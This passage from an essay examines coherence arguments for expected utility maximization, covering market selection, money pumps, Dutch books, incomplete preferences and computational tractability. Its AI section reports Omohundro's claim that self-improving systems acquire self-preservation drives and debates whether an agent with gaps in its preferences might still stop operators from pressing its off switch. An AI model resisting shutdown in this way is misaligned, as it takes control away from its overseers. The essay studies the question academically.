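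Blume and Easley report that Scott Condie compared expected utility maximizers with traders who consider several estimates of the probabilities and judge each portfolio by whichever estimate makes it look worst. This violates the independence axiom. If the economy's total resources are certain, these traders can survive alongside maximizers with correct beliefs by holding safe portfolios, and they have no effect on prices. If total resources are uncertain and the truth lies well inside the range of their estimates, they eventually lose everything, either because they hold safe portfolios and fall behind or because they take risks as if they had incorrect beliefs. So even a complete market eliminates traders who violate the axiom in this way only in some circumstances.

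Conversely, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that a rational trader whose rule doesn't maximize the growth of her share of wealth can lose everything to people whose rules no rational trader would follow. In our betting example, the all-in gambler would lose this way to someone who staked a fifth on weekdays and a quarter on Sundays.

In incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs may not survive. Suppose optimists have pushed up the price of the only asset available. Someone who knows it is overpriced may sensibly spend more now and save less, so her share of the wealth shrinks. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, a badly informed trader survives because no security exists that would let a better-informed trader bet against him. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, likewise find that traders with incorrect beliefs can survive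 and affect prices. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a security for every possible event, but they differ in how far this protects people from their mistakes.

### Dominated strategies that survive

Many plausible kinds of selection and learning can fail to eliminate even *strictly dominated* strategies, as Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*. In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever everyone else does.

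In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples, a large population plays a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2. People occasionally switch to a strategy that is earning more than their own. Because losses are bigger than wins, the population never settles down. When paper is common, people move to scissors, then to rock, and so on. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a "feeble twin" of scissors, which always earns a fixed amount less than scissors.

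Scissors is always better than the twin, so nobody should play the twin. But when paper is common, the twin earns more than paper does, and some people switch to it without comparing it with scissors. By the time they might switch to scissors, rock is doing better than both. If the penalty is 0.31 or less, at least 10% of the population plays the twin at some point in every cycle. Even with a penalty of 0.66, which is large when a win is worth only 1, the twin's share still reaches 1%.

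The general theorem covers any process that meets four conditions.

- Small changes in payoffs or in the mix of strategies change the rates of switching only slightly.
- Strategies that earn more tend to grow, except when the population is in equilibrium.
- The population keeps changing as long as anyone could do better by switching.
- If nobody is using the best strategy, some people start to use it.

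For every such process there is some game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

The best-known process that does eliminate these strategies is the replicator dynamic, in which people meet others at random and are more likely to copy those who earn more. Under this dynamic, scissors always grows faster than its twin in percentage terms, so the twin's share shrinks toward zero. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) identifies a class of processes with this effect. But the result is fragile. The twin survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated people who gave 90% weight to the replicator rule and 10% to choosing directly among better-paying strategies.

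Imitation alone can also protect dominated strategies. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) consider people who meet several others before deciding whom to copy. Suppose someone meets four people playing scissors and one playing the twin, then lists the strategies he has seen. The twin is one of the two entries on his list, though only one person in five was playing it. This advantage for rare strategies can outweigh the twin's payoff penalty. A bias toward common strategies can have the same effect.

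These results are consistent with intelligent agents correcting obvious mistakes. If payoffs stop changing, the dominated strategy disappears under all the processes in Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, and Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who notices that a strategy is dominated should stop using it. The taxi passenger who keeps paying to end up back in Berkeley can presumably notice. But in a large, changing game, an agent may never make the comparison that would reveal that its strategy is dominated. So the coherence argument's second premise is most plausible when the environment is fairly stable or the loss is easy to spot.

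### Foragers whose choices form a cycle

In the examples so far, selection fails to produce maximizers, but it can also produce agents that maximize perfectly and still look inconsistent. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal whose foraging maximizes its fitness can make choices that appear intransitive.

For example, a bird might have to find enough seeds to live through the night. Site A always has one seed and has a 10% chance of a second. Site B has two seeds 80% of the time and otherwise none. Site C has three seeds 40% of the time and otherwise none.

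Suppose first that the bird has time for only one trip. If it needs one seed, it picks A over B, because A is certain to have one. If it needs two, it picks B over C, because B gives it an 80% chance of surviving and C gives it 40%. If it needs three, it picks C over A, because A never has three. An observer who ran these tests on different evenings without checking how hungry the bird was would record A over B, B over C and C over A.

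We can remove this cycle by including the bird's reserves in the description of each choice. A single ranking then fits the bird's choices at any given level of hunger. This redescription is better than most because biologists can weigh a bird and test the prediction that a hungry one will switch from A to C.

But reserves are not always enough. Suppose the bird needs three seeds and has time for two trips, and the same two sites stay open all day. If the sites are A and B, it should start with A. Nine times in ten it finds one seed there and then has an 80% chance of finding the other two at B. One time in ten it finds two, and can get the last one at A. Its chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1, or 82%. If it starts with B, its chance of surviving is 80%. It has an 80% chance of finding two seeds there and can then get the third from A, but if it finds none, it can't get all three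 from either site in the one trip it has left.

If the sites are B and C, the bird should start with B, which gives it a 72% chance of surviving instead of 64%. If they are C and A, it should start with C, which gives it a 64% chance instead of 46%. Its first choices are again A over B, B over C and C over A, but this time it is equally hungry in every test. Only its later options differ, and a trip to A is worth more if B will be open afterward.

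We can restore consistency by describing the bird's situation in terms of both its reserves and its future opportunities. Or we can take the outcomes to be living and dying, with utilities of 1 and 0. The bird then maximizes expected utility every time, so the outcome as-if claim is true of it, although the claim would be false if we took the sites as the outcomes.

This doesn't establish the stable as-if claim. Suppose natural selection has given the bird a rule that works when sites stay open all day. An experimenter then offers it A and B in the morning but always closes B at noon. The bird still starts with A, which now gives it a 19% chance of surviving. Starting with B would have given it an 80% chance. We could predict its choice from the environment in which its ancestors evolved, but not by assuming that it maximizes its chance of surviving the experiment.

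### Whose utility function it is

When selection produces an agent that looks like a maximizer, the utility function that fits its behavior depends on what the environment rewarded. For the gamblers it was the growth of their wealth, and for the bird it was surviving the night. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms last if they keep enough capital, though their owners might have preferred larger dividends. These functions need not match what the agent wants. We can sometimes work out the function from the conditions of survival without studying the agent, but then we have no reason to expect it to fit the agent's behavior once those conditions change.

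Sometimes the function doesn't fit any individual. Alchian supposed that wages rise and every employer says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor will have lower costs, so more of them will survive, and the industry will use less labor for each dollar of capital. An economist who assumed that firms maximize profits would have predicted this change correctly. Similarly, if someone moved the gas stations outside Chicago to a different road, traffic would move there without any driver changing her route, because drivers on other roads would run out of gas.

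In such cases the stable as-if claim can be true of the population without being true of any of its members. That may be enough for an economist to predict how a tax will affect an industry. But the argument that old problems return for heuristic agents is about what a particular successful agent will do when its circumstances change. For example, if the gas stations on the driver's road have just closed, she will keep going until she runs out of gas.

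## Whether inconsistent choices can be exploited

The taxi passenger who paid $150 to end up back in Berkeley lost her money without anyone trying to take it. A driver who knew her preferences could have kept driving her in circles until she ran out of money. The coherence argument depends on losses like this. If anyone who understands an inconsistent agent can take its money, then agents capable enough to protect themselves should be consistent.

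The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument, about software that can rewrite itself. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, concluded that such systems would converge on a design drawn from von Neumann's economics and would acquire drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote for Arbital in 2017. It usually takes this form:

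1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore they will behave as if they maximized expected utility.

Dominated strategies can survive in some changing games, which is a reason to doubt premise 2. Premise 1 is supposed to be a matter of mathematics.

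### Two money pumps

The billiard player who picks the Leeds tournament over York, York over Hull and Hull over Leeds is easy to exploit. Suppose he has a place at Leeds and will pay £1 to move to a tournament he prefers. An exploiter who holds places at York and Hull can swap the player's Leeds place for Hull, then Hull for York, then York for Leeds, charging him £1 each time. The player ends up with his Leeds place again and £3 less, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

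Osborne and Rubinstein describe a pump like this one, and another that works on any choice function that violates property α, even if the agent's pairwise choices don't form a cycle. A shopper violates property α if they choose the better-rated of the two cameras in the experiment, but switch to the one with more megapixels when the inferior third camera is also available.

She owns the camera with more megapixels. An exploiter offers to swap it for the better-rated one if she pays him $1. She is choosing between those two, so she accepts. He then offers to swap the better-rated camera for either of the others if she pays another $1. Now she is choosing among all three, so she takes the one with more megapixels. She has the camera she started with and $2 less. For any violation of property α, an exploiter can alternate in the same way between a larger set of options and a smaller one.

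Both pumps work only if the exploiter knows what the victim will choose, owns the right goods and can keep making offers, and if the victim doesn't notice what is happening. Osborne and Rubinstein point this out and leave readers to judge whether the argument is a persuasive reason to assume that people's choices fit a ranking.

The second pump also requires choices that depend only on what is available at the moment. The diner who switches from salmon to steak when he hears about the snails violates property α, but the waiter couldn't pump him, because once he knows that the kitchen can cook snails, he will still want steak even if the snails run out.

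Yudkowsky concedes that a preference might be too weak for someone to pay even a penny to satisfy it. He suggests considering stronger preferences, and the time people waste by going in circles, which they lose whether or not anyone else gains.

Consistent choices don't protect an agent from every kind of manipulation. A money pump wouldn't work on the employer who interviews alphabetically, because her choices fit a ranking. But a candidate she would score at 80 could change his name to Abbott and get the job ahead of Clark.

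### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky presents examples like these as illustrations of a large family of "coherence theorems". In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people usually cite and argued that none of them establishes premise 1.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the four expected utility axioms. It does not involve trades, losses or exploiters, so getting from the theorem to premise 1 requires a separate argument that an agent violating any of the axioms is liable to lose something. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but it also starts from axioms.

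The Dutch book theorems concern *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to the person who accepts them. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it lands tails, so she spends $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands.

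Less obvious mistakes are also costly. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, a 70% chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains, and a 20% chance of both. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A bookmaker sells her ten tickets at 60 cents each that pay $1 each if it rains. He also sells her ten tickets at 70 cents each that pay $1 each if it rains and the match is cancelled. He refunds these if it stays dry. He then buys ten tickets from her at 20 cents each that pay $1 each if it rains and the match is cancelled, with no refund. She loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match is cancelled.

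A bookmaker can exploit anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, or who revises her beliefs by some rule other than the standard one, *conditionalization*, in which her new probability for an event is her old probability for it given what she has learned. The victim has to be willing to buy and sell any number of tickets at the same price, which Yudkowsky acknowledges no sensible bookie would do. More importantly, these theorems restrict only beliefs, so the billiard player could assign consistent probabilities to everything and still have circular preferences about tournaments.

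Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer to premise 1, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument. Suppose someone going for a walk can take an umbrella, a poncho or nothing. The umbrella scores 6 in any weather, the poncho scores 2 in rain and 7 if it's dry, and taking nothing scores 0 in rain and 10 if it's dry. Neither alternative beats the poncho in both kinds of weather. But if she tosses a coin between the umbrella and nothing, she averages 3 in rain and 8 if it's dry, which is better than the poncho either way.

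The poncho is also not the best choice at any probability of rain. It has a higher expected score than the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 20%, and a higher one than taking nothing only if the chance is above 60%. Wald's theorem generalizes this. With finitely many actions and states of the world, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes the expected score under some set of nonzero probabilities for the states.

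However, the theorem takes the scores as given, so the walker must already be able to compare being damp in a poncho with carrying an umbrella in the sun. Thornley objects that the theorem therefore assumes complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, and can't show that an agent without them will follow a dominated strategy.

Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for every switch from one situation to another, and nobody can make money by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences can't form a cycle. Shah acknowledged that having a price for every switch assumes complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. By the end they agreed about the mathematics, but Shah thought earlier writers had merely left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put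 a theorem into English, while Thornley thought they had made a mistake.

### Pumping agents that look ahead

Even without a suitable theorem, a defender of premise 1 can look for a money pump for each axiom. Yudkowsky's pump for independence uses a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $5 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9, and the second requires it to be below 0.9.

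Yudkowsky imagines a switch, currently at A, and a coin toss in one minute. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A, and gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. A person who prefers B at this point pays a penny to move the switch there. If the coin lands tails and she now prefers the certain $1 million, she pays another penny to move the switch back, and ends up two cents poorer than if she had left it at A.

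She wouldn't fall for this if she thought ahead. Knowing that she would move the switch back after tails, she could refuse to pay the first penny. Or she could pay it and stick with B, though she would later have to turn down a guaranteed million.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson designed the pumps in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* to work on agents who know every trade in advance. He argues that all four axioms are requirements of rationality. But his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so his case for all four axioms depends on the pump for completeness.

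In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales pointed out another weakness in the pump for continuity. Its victim will pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be foolish, but she gets a little safety for each penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

### A gap that costs nothing

Thornley's example of a preferential gap is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar bill comes with the egg.

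Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either A or A−. She starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. Her preferences allow both swaps, yet she ends up with the same egg and a dollar less. This can happen even if she knows about both offers from the beginning. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

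Unlike the billiard player, she never wanted to make either swap, and she could have refused one without going against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has turned down. Once she has given up A, she won't accept A−, so she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so she loses nothing by following the policy.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy did force such an agent to take C when it preferred B. The policy rules out B only if B is worse than something the agent turned down, say A. Since C is worse than B, it is also worse than A. The agent would then have known that giving up A could only lead to something worse, and wouldn't have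 done it.

The policy requires the agent to remember what she has turned down, and it can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose a flood ruins the album just after she gets it, and the original owner offers her the egg without the dollar. The egg alone and nothing at all are both worse than A, so either choice breaks the policy, but she should obviously take the egg. This isn't a counterexample to Thornley's result, since she didn't foresee the flood, but an agent in the real world would need a more flexible rule.

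An agent's preferences can be orderly even if they have gaps. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent. The agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set. In our example, one utility function might put the album far above the egg and another far below it, while both put the egg with a dollar above the egg alone.

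There is more disagreement about what such an agent should do under risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer either box's contents, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make it prefer one item to the other. So it might seem fine to take the right box, without the dollar.

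The left box offers an even chance of the egg with a dollar or the album with a dollar, and the right box offers the same chances without the dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that the agent must prefer the left box. If so, an agent with gaps in its preferences can be irrational even if it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. It doesn't follow that the agent must rank the egg against the album.

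### Acting as if the gap had closed

Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI agents that have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they have no reason to interfere with the off switch. The proposal would fail if capable agents closed their own gaps, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that they would. Wentworth had earlier thought that incomplete preferences were harmless.

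In one example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they will eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. This raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

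If the second offer came three times as often as the first, David would lose by always giving way. They could then draw lots beforehand to give him a one-third chance of giving up his veto, which again leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that if an agent prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them, it can gain by filling in the missing preferences, at random if necessary. They conclude that an agent must maximize utility to avoid dominated strategies.

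They also list problems with the argument. It works only if John and David agree about which offers are likely. John and David also think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade, though this could make sense if a designer or evolution set their preferences beforehand.

The example shows that vetoing both swaps is a mistake, but John and David can avoid it without a complete ranking of their plans. If they accept both swaps, John averages 2 and David 2.5. If they accept only the anchovy swap, John averages 1 and David 3. If they accept only the pepperoni swap, John averages 2.5 and David 1.5. Switching from one of these plans to another always leaves one of them worse off. So they can rule out vetoing both swaps, which is dominated, and still have no preference among the other three plans.

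*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent looks ahead, rules out any plan that is worse than another, and picks freely from the rest. It breaks later ties by avoiding plans that were worse than an option it had earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proofs cover choices under certainty and uncertainty, but they assume the agent knows what it might face.

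Wentworth objected to Petersen that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. In the pizza example, each of the three remaining plans matches a complete ranking. If John and David accept both swaps, they act like someone who prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. In Wentworth's view, the rule just closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the beginning, and an AI that had picked a plan in which the off switch stays unpressed might then prevent its operators from pressing it.

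Petersen's article had already discussed this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water and may do so tomorrow. What it does on one occasion doesn't show that it prefers hay. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that Thornley's proposal needs the gap to exist when the agent considers whether to interfere with the switch, and that other parts of the proposal restrict what the agent does next.

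Wentworth is right that a utility function can fit everything the agent does after it picks a plan, so the outcome as-if claim may be true of a single run. To test the stable claim, we could run the agent again or add a dollar to one of the options. A maximizer that was indifferent between the options would then always take the improved one, while an agent with a gap in its preferences might still take either.

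The agent's gaps can narrow in a more worrying way when new options appear unexpectedly. Suppose it gives up A for B, expecting no further choices, and then learns that it can swap B for A−. It will always keep B, though it has no preference between B and A−. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, such as eggs with various amounts of money and albums with various amounts of money, and the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes. However many new options appear, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

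Options don't always divide into separate classes. In Wentworth and Lorell's full example, John and David both like sausage best, so they can compare it with anchovy or mushroom, but they can't compare anchovy with mushroom. No such division fits these preferences, so the limit doesn't apply. Petersen also leaves out cases that combine unexpected options with chance events.

### Pressure toward consistency

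Inconsistency could still harm agents enough to push them toward maximizing utility, even if nothing forces them to become full maximizers. Katja Grace argues this in the AI Impacts essay that discusses the twitching creature. She thinks the pressure could come from the agent itself, its maker, or competitors that waste less.

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting him to evenings. The user now pays an extra dollar a week for classes he can't attend. If the program is trying to get him a good membership and save him money, but weighs these goals differently each time, it has a reason to change, although we could still insist that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

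For this reason, Grace thinks we have to look inside the agent and not only at its behavior. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to leave eventually.

Levine likewise suggests that competition may select against agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. That is a reason to expect fewer cyclic preferences, but not fewer preference gaps, since an agent with gaps that follows Thornley's policy doesn't lose money this way.

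Shah and Grace agreed on more than their essays suggest. In the comments on the AI Impacts essay, Grace distinguished having goals weakly (being drawn toward some outcomes at least sometimes) from pursuing them consistently and effectively. Both accepted that coherence arguments give an agent with weak goals a reason to pursue them more consistently. Shah objected to arguments that start from intelligence alone and conclude that the agent must have goals.

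Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised the more basic objection that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. If we define the agent's preferences by its behavior, some utility function always fits. We could instead define them by what is inside the agent, but we don't yet know what to look for. He compared utility to health points in a video game. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but it doesn't follow that real people have them.

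Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if theorems showed that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as if patients had health points, this would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but said it would be a terrible guide to building an artificial liver. The comparison suggests that a utility function may be good enough to predict which of two offers an agent will accept, but of little use for working out how the agent will change when someone retrains it.

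### The cost of repair

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes several conditions that must hold before an agent fixes an inconsistency. The agent must detect the problem, which can be hard when it arises from the combination of many preferences. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth its attention. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that losing the money was fine because it wanted every trade. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

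An agent that relies on heuristics may not even meet the first condition. A player choosing among 20 tournaments would have to compare 190 pairs and check 1,140 groups of three for cycles. Grace admits that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and notes that humans haven't become consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Bales doubts that full protection from money pumps would be worth the effort even for a very capable AI. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet their boards go on voting this way, presumably because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit these cycles.

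Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent usually has easier methods than exploiting its inconsistent preferences. They can lie to it, threaten it or use their better knowledge of the stock market. An agent with limited resources might therefore gain more from learning about finance than from making its preferences consistent.

Making inconsistent preferences consistent can also look like a loss to the agent who has them. Suppose the billiard player hires an assistant to choose his tournaments and tells the assistant to rank Leeds first, York second and Hull third. The assistant will then pay to move him from Hull to Leeds, though he prefers Hull to Leeds. Any other consistent ranking would also go against at least one of his preferences. Bales makes the same point about an AI that designs its successor.

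He concludes that the pressure is limited but should make advanced AI systems somewhat more like expected utility maximizers, especially in common situations where someone might exploit them.

An agent can also avoid exploitation in simpler ways, without changing its preferences. Grace describes a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball when the price is anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it also doesn't mind whether it sells at those prices, it might buy at 15, sell at 10, and lose five blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a single price, such as 12. But it could buy only at 10 or less and sell only at 15 or more, as a shop does with foreign currency. Or it could remember what it paid and refuse to sell for less, which is how Thornley's policy would work here.

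Remembering what he has turned down would protect the billiard player too, although he would have to give up something he wants. Suppose he follows Thornley's policy and trades his Leeds place and £1 for the place at Hull. The exploiter then offers him York for another £1. He prefers York to Hull, but he refuses because he has already turned down Leeds, which he prefers to York. The exploiter has made £1 from a swap the player was happy with and can't get any more, but no ranking of the three tournaments fits the player's choices.

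## What limited computation does to consistent choice

With 200 tournaments instead of 20, the billiard player would have about 1.3 million groups of three to check for cycles in his preferences. A laptop can check them in a moment. Planning a whole season is much harder if he can enter any combination of tournaments and the value of each depends on which others he enters. Twenty tournaments then allow about a million different seasons, and 200 allow about 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to go through.

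A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of groups of three grows roughly with the cube of the number of tournaments, so twice as many tournaments means about eight times as much work. The number of possible seasons, by contrast, doubles with every tournament we add. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some polynomial-time method solves it. This standard is generous, since it allows methods that are too slow to be useful, such as one whose steps grow with the hundredth power of the problem's size.

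For many problems, nobody knows a method much faster than trying everything. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is easy, though. Similarly, Basu and Sabin point out in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that solving a Sudoku puzzle can take hours, while checking a finished one takes seconds. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

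Computational hardness matters to the as-if view even though an as-if maximizer doesn't have to calculate anything. If finding the best option is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no quick procedure, conscious or unconscious, will find it every time.

### What shopping records can show

Choosing the best basket of goods on a budget can be an NP-hard problem, but consumers' purchases can't show that the problem was too hard for them to solve. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved that if any utility function fits a finite record of what a consumer bought, then a tractable one fits it too.

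Suppose a shopper with $10 a week for fruit buys six pounds of apples and two of pears when apples cost $1 a pound and pears $2. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two pounds of apples and six of pears. Her real tastes may be very complicated, but a simple function fits both receipts. It uses the pounds of each fruit to calculate two totals, apples plus twice the pears and twice the apples plus the pears, and takes the lower one. Each basket she bought scores 10, and no other basket she could have afforded that week scores more. For goods sold by weight, Afriat's theorem gives a function like this for any consistent set of receipts, and a computer can find the best affordable basket under it in polynomial time.

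So computational complexity alone doesn't refute the claim that a consumer's past purchases look as if she were maximizing utility, though an easily maximized utility function that fits those purchases may mispredict what she will buy next week.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) points out that a program can store the best choice from any particular menu, or from any finite list of menus, and look it up when needed. Limits on computation therefore restrict how an agent's choices can vary across all the menus it might face, but not what it picks from any one of them.

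### Many risky decisions at once

Camara considers an agent that makes many risky decisions together, like an investor buying shares in hundreds of companies. The agent is consistent if its choices maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, as the four axioms require. It is tractable if the time it needs to choose grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of its options.

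The agent can do badly by making its decisions one at a time, even though its choice in one doesn't limit its options in the others. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She can choose to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and she has the same choice about a pear, with the same coin toss. If she picks heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is sure to eat. But if she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good both times, so she may end up with two pieces of fruit on heads and none on tails.

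Camara's first theorem covers agents that don't care which decision a gain comes from. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can be consistent and tractable only if its utility function is a sum with a separate term for each decision. To maximize a sum like this, the agent can make every decision in isolation, which economists call *narrow bracketing*. (Most people seem to do this in the laboratory, as Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, reports.)

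For an investor who cares only about her total income, the utility function is a sum of separate terms only if she values every extra dollar equally, which makes her indifferent to risk. The theorem therefore implies that if she is risk-averse, as investors usually are, she can't always maximize her expected utility in a reasonable time.

Camara proves the theorem by turning logic puzzles into gambles. Suppose a host has a list of requests such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob", and wants to grant as many as possible. This problem is NP-hard, even though each request mentions only two people. To turn it into gambles, we give each request an equal segment of a wheel. For each guest, an agent chooses between two gambles. One wins on every segment whose request would be granted by inviting that guest, and the other wins on every segment whose request would be granted by leaving them out. If the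 agent wants at least one win and gains nothing from a second, its chance of getting what it wants is the share of requests granted, so the best set of gambles gives the host's best guest list. Camara shows that some version of this trick works for every utility function the theorem excludes.

Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that the result holds despite the common objection that people aren't computers. If someone could always pick the best gambles quickly, we could solve some of the hardest problems in science and industry by asking her to choose among gambles.

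### Decisions that depend on each other

The best choice in one decision can depend on another. Whether a person wants snow boots or a swimsuit, for example, depends on where she lives. But she can work out what she would buy in each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city with the best plan. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing*. He proves that an agent can maximize utility this way in polynomial time if its decisions aren't too interdependent and it can quickly compute the utility of any single outcome.

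He measures entanglement by the *Hadwiger number*, roughly the size of the largest group in which every decision, or cluster of decisions, is linked to every other. The method is fast if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. With a thousand decisions, that might mean a group of about ten.

Camara also offered a proof that a consistent agent with more entangled decisions can't be tractable, but it assumes a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the original hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, grows exponentially in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method whose time grows more slowly than exponentially. The stronger version is also false, because it would have ruled out such methods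 even for a computer with extra help, and Anthropic's method needs none.

The new methods are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. But Camara defines tractability by what happens as problems grow without limit, so this part of his argument no longer works as he wrote it.

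Camara's paper also contains a weaker version of the result that still stands, which relies on a more cautious conjecture, NP ⊄ P/poly. This conjecture is like P ≠ NP, but it also rules out polynomial-time methods that use a cheat sheet of polynomial length for each problem size. If it is true, the Hadwiger number of a consistent and tractable agent can't grow as fast as any fixed power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. The agent's decisions can depend on each other more than Camara originally concluded, but it still has to make most of them nearly in isolation.

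Nobody has proved NP ⊄ P/poly. A proof would also settle P versus NP, which Computational Complexity still listed as open on December 3, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved. He raised it to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) because Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved a related conjecture.

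### What isolation can cost

An agent could accept all this and make each decision in isolation. Its choices would be consistent and quick, but they might do very badly by its own objective function.

Camara's construction shows how. Suppose an agent faces 98 decisions, each between an option G and an option B. One spin of a wheel with 100 equal segments decides all the results. The first decision's G wins on segment 1, the second's on segment 2, and so on up to segment 98. Every B wins on segments 99 and 100. The agent's payoff is the square root of its number of wins, so the first win is worth 1 and a second adds about 0.41.

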